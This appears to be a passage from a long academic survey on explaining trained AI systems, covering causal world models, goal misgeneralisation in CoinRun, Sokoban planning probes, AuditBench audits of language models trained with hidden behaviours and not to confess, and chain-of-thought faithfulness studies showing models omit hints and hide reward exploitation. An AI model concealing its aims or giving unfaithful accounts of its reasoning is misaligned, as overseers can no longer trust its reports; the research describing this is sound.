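Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that an accurate model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to justify conclusions about nature, though many scientists hope to learn about nature this way. A reliability check compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and a faithfulness check compares the explanation with the model. Neither check tests whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

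In 2021, DeGrave and others trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources as the training images, but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps highlighted parts of the lungs, but also the edges of the pictures and the markers that show left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were correct that the networks used the markers. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers indicated the source. The maps did not distinguish the markers from signs of disease, and people could do so only because they knew what radiologists look for and where the images came from.

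Testing at new hospitals exposed that shortcut, but it wouldn't expose one that works at every hospital. Suppose staff in every available hospital position sick patients differently from healthy ones. Posture and disease would then always occur together, like the beep and the red light at the crossing, and only a case that separates them, such as a sick patient lying in the healthy position, would reveal which one a network uses. Researchers would have to create such a case by altering an image, or look for one in a ward with a fixed positioning protocol, and they can do so only if they already know something about disease and posture.

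In their last case, the model is right about every possible input. Two such models could still compute the answers by different steps, only one of which matches the steps in nature. Both are perfectly reliable, and each can be explained faithfully. A scientist who happens to have the matching model will believe something true about nature, but only by luck, since with the other model she would have had the same evidence for a false belief.

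For many practical purposes, this case is less worrying than it looks. If the inputs are the causes of the outcome, a model that is right about every combination of them also predicts correctly what will happen when someone changes one. This is true even if its internal steps are nothing like nature's, just as the network that learned modular addition with waves still gives the right sums. But the model can't establish the mechanism. With the lamp, by contrast, the input is not a cause, so even a perfect record of predictions doesn't show what would happen if someone changed it.

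Oh and Jin think that building causal structure into the model doesn't remove the problem. If developers force a medical model to base its output on the right anatomical variables, it can no longer substitute posture for disease, and a faithful explanation will describe real structure at that level. But that structure is a claim about medicine that the developers supplied, and the network may still compute each variable from pixels in a way quite unlike what happens in the body. Design can therefore bring causal knowledge into a system, which is an advantage, but building in an assumption doesn't show that it is true.

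Oh and Jin accept that explanations added after training can still help science by suggesting hypotheses, provided that theory or further experiments give scientists a reason to take them seriously. An earlier paper by Oh, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), argued that imperfect approximations of a model can still yield justified scientific understanding. The two positions are compatible if scientists treat an explanation as the start of an investigation.

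### What a robust agent must have learned

The evidence so far suggests that networks can predict well while learning little about causes. Two theorems from Google DeepMind suggest otherwise. They show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do, regardless of its architecture and training.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes one decision to maximise some known measure of success, called utility. The environment then changes, and the agent is told what has changed but gets no further training. A doctor is in this position when she moves to a ward where every patient has had an unfamiliar treatment. The changes are interventions σ that fix, shift or flip a variable, or choose at random between several such changes. The agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best possible decision rule, and the theorem requires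 that for every such σ

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ

where π_σ is the agent's rule for choosing, π*_σ is the best rule, and δ is the most regret allowed. If δ is 0, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for everything that influences its utility. If δ is small, the errors grow in proportion to it, and some weak causal links may be lost. The converse holds as well, since anyone with the causal model can work out good decisions for all these changes.

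The proof contains a recipe for reading the causal model out of the agent's choices, and we can try it on the school. Suppose the robot must decide whether to drive on before it can see the street. Stopping is worth 0, driving on is worth 1 if the road is clear, and driving on is worth −3 if there are children in it. Engineers tell the robot that with probability q they will light the lamp and otherwise leave things alone, and that with probability 1 − q they will clear the road. If p is the chance of children when someone lights the lamp, driving on is worth

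q(1 − 4p) + (1 − q) = 1 − 4pq

The best choice switches from driving to stopping when q reaches 1/(4p), so the engineers raise q until the robot switches and calculate p from that threshold. A robot that distinguishes the lamp's association with the children from its effect on them switches at q = 0.5, which gives p = 0.5. A robot that confuses the two uses p = 0.82 and switches at about q = 0.3. If the threshold is again 0.5 when the engineers repeat the procedure with the lamp off, they have learned, without examining the network's internals, that the robot treated the lamp as having no effect on the children.

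The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent has to cope with interventions on every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. Its decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine its utility, which excludes most moving robots. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose decisions do have such effects. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem excludes rare, finely balanced cases in which a cause leaves the expected utility unchanged.

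The theorem is also consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, so it can't become robust in this sense from such data. Both critics and defenders of trained networks can therefore use the result. It implies that a sufficiently robust agent has the causal knowledge, but also that an agent trained only on ordinary afternoons outside the school will fail some of the tests, unless its training or design happens to favour the right causal model.

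### Agents that can pursue many goals

The later theorem replaces new environments with new goals. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reply that an agent can't reliably achieve a wide range of long goals without one. Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities P for what follows each action. The agent can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of up to n steps in sequence, and the agent's chance of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. An observer can then estimate each P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

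√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The observer gets the estimates by offering the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the robot's brakes stop it within a metre on a wet road 70% of the time. The observer asks the robot to make ten attempts, and to choose beforehand between stopping within a metre "at most k times" and "more than k times". The observer learns the choice from the robot's first action. At k = 6, a good agent picks "more than 6", which has a 65% chance. At k = 7, it switches to "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. From the switch at 7 out of 10, the observer can infer that the agent's behaviour fits a probability of about 0.7.

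Ten attempts make a goal of 21 steps. If the robot always reaches at least 90% of the best success rate for goals of that length, the error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.15. For goals of 201 steps, the limit is about 0.05. The guarantee is much less useful for rare events. If a child runs out after one action in a thousand, the error at 201 steps could still be over 0.003, three times the probability of the event. An agent can therefore be very capable in general while its policy contains almost no information about the accidents people most want explained.

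Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became competent at longer goals. A second theorem shows that an agent whose goals extend only to the next step needs no such model. Its choices can be optimal without revealing anything about the probabilities. This exception matters because many networks that researchers want to explain only classify a picture or predict what comes next.

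The model is also only partly causal. It covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but not how variables affect each other at the same moment. A robot that can't touch the lamp may achieve all its goals without learning whether the lamp affects the children or the children affect the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Their theorem also assumes that the agent sees everything, so it doesn't cover a robot whose view of a child is blocked by a van. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that agents with a narrower range of goals already carry enough information to recover a model.

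The procedures work after training and don't need access to the weights, so they are a counterexample to the claim that causal knowledge must be designed in before anyone can extract it. They recover information contained in the agent's choices, but Richens and colleagues note that the agent may not use this information as a model, for instance to plan, so the theorem alone doesn't establish that the agent represents it. The procedures also recover the true probabilities to within some error, whereas an explanation of a mistake should cite what the robot wrongly expected. A variant can recover those expectations if we assume that the agent acts consistently on its own model.

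### Othello and orbits

Experiments on what trained networks learn have given mixed results. In 2022 Kenneth Li and others studied Othello-GPT, a small language model that was trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves and was never shown a board. Richens and Everitt recount that researchers could still read the state of the board from the model's activations. When the researchers edited this internal board state, the predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even for positions outside the training data. Such an intervention is much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

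Richens and colleagues warn that relying on such consistent changes risks circular reasoning, because an agent that responds consistently to interventions must already have a causal model. This worry applies when researchers assume the consistency, but with Othello-GPT they observed it, using edits that could have failed. However, Othello is also an easy case because each move changes the board by a fixed rule, so the list of moves determines the board completely and there can be no hidden common cause.

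Keyon Vafa and colleagues report a less encouraging result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, to see whether it would draw on Newton's laws. Its force predictions were poor. The formula that best summarised them was not Newton's law of gravitation, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. This kind of test shows what a network learns readily from a few new examples, so it could miss knowledge that the further training did not bring out. Still, the result is what one would expect if predicting a planet's next position doesn't require knowledge of forces, just as Kepler could describe the orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them.

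Engineers could improve the network outside the school without changing its explanation tool. If they switched the lamp at random in every training scene, the network would learn to output 0.5 whether the lamp was lit or dark. The tool would then give the lamp a score of 0, which would be true of both the network and the street. But the robot would lose a useful warning, since on ordinary afternoons the lamp lets it guess correctly 82% of the time. To keep the warning and still reflect that lighting the lamp changes nothing, the network would need to output 0.82 when the timer lights the lamp and 0.5 when an engineer does. A network that sees only the lamp has just one output for a lit lamp. It could learn both if it had an extra input showing whether the timer or an engineer had set the lamp, as long as the training scenes included both cases.

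## Can a trained system's goals be identified after training?

The bystander who watches the delivery robot stop beside the van will probably say that it is trying not to hit anyone. Whether the robot has that goal depends on what "goal" means, and researchers use the word for three different things.

One candidate for a trained system's goal is its training objective, the number that training pushes up or down. For a robot that learned by copying careful drivers, this is the loss. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, it is the total reward, the points that the developers' code awards for certain outcomes. The objective shapes the network during training, but the finished network doesn't necessarily contain a representation of it.

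A goal can also be a represented target, a pattern inside the system that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. If the robot has such a pattern, an engineer could alter it to make the robot head for a different outcome.

Observers attribute purposes to a system because this predicts its behavior. Saying that a robot "wants to get back to the depot" may predict its evening route very well, even if the robot only follows a stored list of turns. If someone closes a road on that route, the prediction fails because the list gives the robot no way to look for another one.

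### What an explanation by reasons requires

People usually explain an action by what it was for. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) imagine asking a cook why she put a pot on the hob. She would say that she wants pasta carbonara, not that the pot was full of water and the hob was free. Her answer gives a motivating reason, which combines something she wants with a belief that the pot will help her get it. A motivating reason differs from a justification. If a robot stops for a plastic bag when there is also a child behind a van, the child's presence justifies stopping but isn't why the robot stopped.

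When an explanation leaves out the reasons, people tend to supply their own. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-driving car that reads a 20 km/h sign as 50 because debris covers its camera. The car speeds up, hits an unseen bump and crashes into a wall. A complete explanation covers how the car represented the sign, what caused that representation (the debris), and what contributed to the crash without affecting the representation (the bump). People who aren't told one of these parts may guess it wrongly, often by imagining what a person would have thought. Jacovi and colleagues cite evidence that computer science students who study AI do this too.

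Some philosophers have argued that XAI methods do reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, denies this on both of the main accounts of what such explanations are:

- On causal accounts, a reason is a state that causes or disposes the agent to act, and it involves a normative attitude, roughly that the agent takes something to count in favour of the action. Graff finds it unclear how the states of a black-box model could ground such an attitude.
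- On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation shows the decision in a good light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives it must be able to say accurately why the decision seemed a good idea, which assumes that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Black-box models don't meet this condition.

Graff concludes that XAI outputs are better understood as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons may lead users to rely on them too much.

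This argument is convincing for a loan classifier with a list of importance scores. Low income may have reduced an applicant's score, but the bank is the one that worries about losing money. The argument is less convincing for an agent that represents a target internally. An engineer could then say which outcome the robot was steering towards and how it represented the street, which is much of what the cook's answer provides. Whether steering towards an outcome amounts to valuing it is a philosophical question, but researchers can test whether the robot contains such a target.

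*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* points out another difference: people who give reasons go on to regulate their conduct by them. A heat map of one of the robot's driving decisions has no effect on its later ones.

### The coin and the wall

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. On those levels, an agent that seeks the coin and one that just goes right earn the same reward, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them play.

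When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. It still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, so it had kept its skills. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains capable in a new setting but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded.

An agent's success rate can be misleading evidence of its goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a program that only moved or jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The trained agent may have collected slightly more coins just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, not because it had an interest in coins.

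Moving the coin shows that the agent's goal isn't to get the coin, but it doesn't show whether the goal is to reach the wall or to keep moving right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. Experiments like this can rule out only goals that someone has thought of.

An agent can also adopt a means as its goal. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests but was rewarded only for opening the chests. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. On mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

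Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of each level learned to collect them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a test of whether behaviour is goal-directed at all. It compares two probabilities for an observed sequence of moves τ:

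p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

R is a possible goal, d is a fixed rule that assigns a move to each situation, and η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A larger p_agent means the moves look more like the pursuit of some goal. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to a policy that got stuck when its starting point changed. The possible goals in this test were all the accessible squares. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that in large environments the calculation quickly becomes intractable and a useful prior over goals is hard to define.

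### Preferences and mistakes

An agent that runs past a coin might have the goal of collecting coins but fail to recognise one that isn't beside a wall. This possibility is a serious problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal. These functions always include the one that is zero everywhere, because every action then earns the same reward. A robot's careful driving is therefore optimal even if the robot cares about nothing. Researchers can exclude the zero function by adding a requirement, such as that the observed behaviour must beat the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible. If the agent always acts optimally, they can also remove much of the remaining ambiguity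 by observing it in enough different environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider agents that make mistakes. Suppose the robot always passes parked vans at a distance of 30 centimetres. It may want to avoid children but underestimate how fast they run. It may know their speed but care more about saving time. It may even want to hit children but always choose the action that is worst for that goal.

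Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for what to do in each situation. A pair fits the observed behaviour if

p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner fits, since a planner could ignore R and output π regardless. The perverse robot fits as well. If −p is the planner defined by (−p)(R) = p(−R), then

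(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, does not rule out such absurd pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann, like Rao, measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Two minus signs add very little to a program, so the perverse robot is about as simple as the sensible one. Some empty explanations are even simpler. One pairs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. A realistic explanation tends to be longer because it has to describe the agent's particular biases.

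These results depend on using a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann admit nobody knows how to define. But more observation would not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent does in every situation. They conclude that inferring people's preferences requires assumptions about rationality that can't be derived from behaviour alone.

Engineers are in a better position with a network because they can also inspect its computation. If they find a component that consistently underestimates children's speed, the 30-centimetre gap looks like a mistake. They can also exclude the perverse robot by defining a target as whatever outcome the network's computation steers towards. This definition is also an assumption, but a sensible one for predicting and controlling the robot.

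### Estimating intentions from behaviour

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that the observer has to supply the candidate goals, and they test how well those goals fit the agent's behaviour. Their method works on any agent whose behaviour they can record. They sort the situations the agent meets into a limited number of states, then count how often it takes each action in each state and what happens next. These counts give a network of probabilities called a policy graph.

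The observer next proposes a "desire" d, defined as taking a certain action a_d in certain states, such as docking when next to the charger. The agent's intention to fulfil it from state s is the probability that it will do so:

I_d(s) = Σ P(sequence) · P(a_d | last state of the sequence)

The sum covers every sequence of states and actions that leads from s to a state where the agent can fulfil the desire. Suppose that at one junction the delivery robot turns towards its depot 80% of the time, reaches the charger on 90% of those trips, and always docks when it gets there. Its intention to dock is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.72. The observer also sets a commitment threshold and disregards any intention below it. With a lower threshold, the observer can explain more of the agent's behaviour, but more of the explanations will be wrong.

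Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on agents playing Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make and deliver onion soup. They built the graphs from 1,500 episodes. In one state, an agent held a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to serve was 0.505, just above the threshold of 0.5. The method could therefore answer three questions:

- What does the agent intend to do? Serve soup.
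- Why does it interact with the pot? Doing so raises the expected probability of serving by 0.08.
- How will it serve? It will pick up the soup, move right, move down and hand the soup over.

The other 49.5% of the time, the agent gave up on serving. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues traced this to the agent's partner, which often also took a dish and then stopped cooking because its hands were full. The first agent often let the partner serve instead.

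Every number in these answers comes from recorded events, and an agent that moved at random scored very low. But the method can't be used to reason about actions the agent never took during recording. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also warn that not every agent has explicit intentions, but they argue that attributing intentions is useful even where it isn't strictly correct.

Another weakness of the formula is that it measures how likely an outcome is, not whether the agent acts for the sake of it. Suppose the only road from the junction to the depot passes a bakery. The robot then passes the bakery 80% of the time, so the formula assigns it a stronger intention to pass the bakery than to dock. Engineers could find out which outcome the robot is pursuing by opening a second road to the depot that avoids the bakery and making the old road slower.

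### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead is important. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game without an explicit world model. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that updated its activations three times before each move. They wanted to know whether it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and followed them when it acted.

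The researchers first used two probes for each square of the board. One predicted whether the agent would later push a box off the square, and in which direction. The other predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from where. Each probe used only the 32 activations for that square, yet did far better than similar probes that used the visible board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes from both ends at once, and sometimes abandoned one that led nowhere. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start, the plan decoded by the probes became more accurate.

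They then edited the plan. At chosen squares they replaced the activations g with

g′ = g + w

where w is the direction a probe had learned for an answer such as "never" or "down". They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box to a target by a short or a long route. The agent normally chose the short one. The researchers added "never" along the short route, added a direction at the start of the long one, and counted how often the agent solved the level the long way. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes.

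| Layer edited | Agent walks the long path | Same, with untrained probes | Agent pushes the box the long way | Same, with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes often succeeded too, though their results varied widely, so disrupting the short route was sometimes enough. But the trained probes did better in every comparison, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. This is strong evidence that the agent represents its plan and uses it. The agent also began to benefit from extra thinking time around when these representations formed during training.

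However, knowing an agent's plan does not fully reveal its goal. Both routes solved the level, so the edits changed how the agent solved it but not what it was trying to achieve. An engineer can read from the plan which target the agent will push a box onto. To find out why it pushes boxes onto targets at all, she would need levels that separate this aim from others that fit the training, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

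Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in another kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but whether generic agents learn to plan in generic environments remains open. A 2024 study by Jenner and others found evidence of look-ahead in a chess-playing network but did not examine a wider capacity to plan.

### Searching language models for hidden aims

The Sokoban researchers knew which concepts to look for, but an auditor may not know what goal a language model has, and the model may conceal it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for practising such audits. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret geopolitical loyalties. Some models learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The document method drew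 on a 2025 study in which Samuel Marks and others audited a language model trained to have a hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all 56 models not to confess.

Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as the auditor. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits with chat alone and in 58.0% when it also had the best tool. That tool used a helper model to write many different openings, which the target continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

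Tools that examined or altered the target's activations did less well. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit, and an edit meant to make the target more honest reduced success to 22.3%. But internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing.

The models' internals may have held useful evidence despite the low scores. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes neglected a tool, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. But this auditor knew that each model had something hidden to find and was allowed ten guesses, which made the task easier than a real audit.

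Audit success depended heavily on how developers had trained the model. The best tool succeeded in over 80% of audits of models that had learned from documents, even after the stronger training against confessing. For models that had learned from conversations, the stronger training removed most of the tool's advantage. Developers can therefore make a model's aims harder to find without changing its architecture.

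Even a correct guess identifies only a behavioural tendency. A model that defers to its users may represent their approval as a target, or it may have learned a habit of agreeing. An auditor would need an intervention like the one in Sokoban to tell which.

### Writing the goal into the design

Developers may still need this search even if they specify the goal themselves. In CoinRun, they specified the reward correctly, but the agent learned to pursue something else.

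The agents that Langosco and colleagues trained had a separate component, the "critic", that rated situations by estimating future reward. Another component, the "actor", learned to choose moves that led to highly rated situations. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's ratings were much higher at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The actor did not pursue this goal, since it went straight through the wall when the wall was permeable, even though the critic's rating was highest just before it. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have been wrong about both the reward and the agent's behaviour.

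The actor and critic could disagree because the critic only trains the actor and has no part in choosing moves afterwards. A system could instead compute each choice directly from a specified goal, as in Yann LeCun's proposal for a separate cost module. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, offers another such design. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, describe agents with two explicit components: beliefs, which are probabilities for the hidden states of the world, and preferences, which are log-probabilities that favour certain observations. The agent scores each plan by its expected free energy, roughly

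G = −(expected log-preference) − (expected information gain)

and favours plans with a low score. In their example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left or right, where it may find cheese or a shock, or consult a cue first. An observer can read its beliefs and preferences and reconstruct why it consulted the cue.

This design also supplies the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing. The designers have fixed the planner, so any odd behavior must come from the agent's beliefs, its preferences or its model of the world. But this holds only for agents built this way. Someone who fits an active-inference model to an ordinary network has to assume that the network plans the same way.

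Wilson and colleagues also use the theory to measure how much agency a system has. Their measure, empowerment, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will observe:

empowerment = max I(A; O)

where A is the action, O the observation, I the information they share, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. A robot that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of one bit, and a robot with jammed controls has none. Two robots with the same controls and surroundings have the same empowerment even if one avoids children and the other chases them. The measure can therefore indicate how much a system controls, but not what it wants.

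Even explicit preferences have to refer to something. If a designer makes a robot prefer not to observe a collision, the robot could satisfy that preference by turning its camera away. If she instead writes "keep away from children", the robot still needs a trained network to identify children. That network may have learned to respond to small figures in school uniform, and the designer would have to test it to find out.

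## Can a trained model learn to explain itself?

Developers can train a network to report on itself, or train it so that researchers can test explanations of it more easily, without changing its general architecture. The delivery robot, for example, might keep its present network and learn to announce that it has stopped for a child behind a van. Language models already explain their answers when asked, but these explanations often leave out what produced the answer.

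### An explanation is more output

A language model writes by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that it does the same when someone asks it to explain an answer:

1. The model produces an answer.
2. When someone asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts another piece of text.
3. An explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on facts about the first run, such as its activations.
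4. The model has no access to those facts during the second run.
5. So the second text cannot reflect them, accurately or otherwise.

Sarkar calls such a text an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it appears to explain. He recalls the New York lawyers who cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and when it said yes, they treated that answer as evidence about its earlier output.

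Sarkar still thinks these texts can be useful. Someone checking whether a spreadsheet formula is correct needs an account of the formula, not of the network that wrote it, and a model can often provide one. Like the justifications Rex built for expert systems, such an account can be sound without being faithful. He wants the interface to warn users that the account doesn't explain the model's behaviour.

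Step 4 is too strong, though, because most language models are transformers, which can draw on activations from earlier positions in a text, including those where they wrote the answer. They therefore have access to part of the record when they explain that answer. But ordinary training rewards a model for predicting what people would write, and a plausible explanation does that as well as a true one. Sarkar's argument shows that a faithful explanation isn't guaranteed, but not that it's impossible.

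### Reasoning written before the answer

Reasoning models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer. This text is more likely to be faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the answer can depend on it. But the chain of thought may still leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user favours a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the chain of thought should acknowledge it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). The models acknowledged hints about the user's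 opinion 53.9% of the time, and hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5%. A 2025 study by Chen and others found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Developers can probably influence these rates, since training method and model family predicted them better than model size did. The exact figures are less reliable, because the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points when Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways.

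A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, but a final answer is usually much shorter than the reasoning behind it and would omit many things anyway. Whatever the cause, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

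Models also acknowledge some kinds of influence more often than others. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Chen and others found that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases. As other researchers have argued, a chain of thought can still help someone monitor a model, because it may reveal a dangerous plan even if it omits other influences. But when a chain of thought shows nothing suspicious, a monitor can't infer that it includes everything that affected the answer.

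### People get their reasons wrong too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often can't observe the processes behind their own choices, and instead infer a plausible cause. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation confabulation. In "choice blindness" experiments, researchers secretly hand people the option they rejected, and many then explain why they chose it.

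The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare human introspection with that of language models in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses to research by the AI company Anthropic. They note that people have genuine introspection, but mostly for slow, step-by-step thinking. They also recall an earlier finding that a language model's description of how it added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

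A few false explanations don't prove that a model can't introspect at all, since people also give false explanations of themselves and can still introspect. This similarity doesn't make a model's false explanations any safer to rely on, because listeners have long experience of how people think and where they deceive themselves, and far less experience of models. Engineers can also rerun a model's decision with one factor changed and then train the model on the result, which psychologists can't do with a person.

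### Causal self-talk

Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022), in *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, trained an agent so that its reports about its beliefs would affect what it did. They wanted a method of explanation to meet five requirements:

- It should be grounded, so that its terms mean something to outsiders.
- It should be flexible enough to produce explanations in different forms, such as labels or sentences.
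- It should interfere as little as possible with the system's performance.
- It should work on networks of any size.
- It should be faithful, ideally so that changing the report changes the behaviour to match.

A decoder, like a probe, translates a network's internal state into readable terms. It can meet the first four but fails the last because its output has no effect on the network. Roy and colleagues start with a decoder and make its output affect the network.

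Their agent has a memory mₜ, which it updates at each moment t from what it observes, xₜ, and which determines its actions. The decoder g turns the memory into a message:

zₜ = g(mₜ)

The obvious repair is to feed the message back, so that the next memory depends on it:

mₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₜ)

This barely helps. The message tells the agent only what its memory already contains, so the agent has no reason to use it. Roy and colleagues therefore replace the current memory with an older one, mₛ, from earlier in the same episode:

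m′ₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ, mₛ)

The agent no longer has what it learned between s and t, and the message is its best source for that information. Engineers could do the same with the delivery robot by deleting its memory of the last few seconds, giving it the message "child behind the van", and training it to stay where it is.

Roy and colleagues tried three ways of training the agent to use the message. The first rewards the agent for succeeding at its task after its memory has been rolled back. The second trains it to reconstruct the lost memory, and the third trains it to act as it would have with that memory intact.

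They tested the method in a simulated building with a central room and four outer rooms, each containing a duck. The ducks looked identical but carried nonsense tags such as "dax" and "gavagai". The agent repeatedly had to find the duck with a given tag, and before each new search the tags had a 10% chance of changing places. To do well, it had to remember which duck was where. In its messages, it reported which room it believed each tag was in.

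To test faithfulness, the researchers inserted a message that the tag was in a randomly chosen room, and recorded whether the agent went there next. An ordinary decoder had no influence on where the agent went, and feeding the decoder's output back to the agent made it go to the named room only slightly more often than chance. All three versions of causal self-talk raised that rate substantially, while the agents earned about as much reward as before. The results were weaker when the messages were simple sentences about one tag. Training by reward still worked best, and training the agent to reconstruct its memory hardly worked.

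Roy and colleagues always reset the agent's memory to the start of the episode in their experiments, and they had to do the same whenever they inserted a message. They therefore showed that the message can direct an agent that remembers nothing else. An agent with its memory intact might rely on that memory instead of the message, and the researchers acknowledge that a more complex task would require it to combine the two. They also trained the messages on the known true positions of the ducks. Nobody has a comparable list of true answers for most of what a robot on a street might believe. The messages covered only beliefs about where things were, and the researchers left goals and plans to later work.

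### Training a model to be testable

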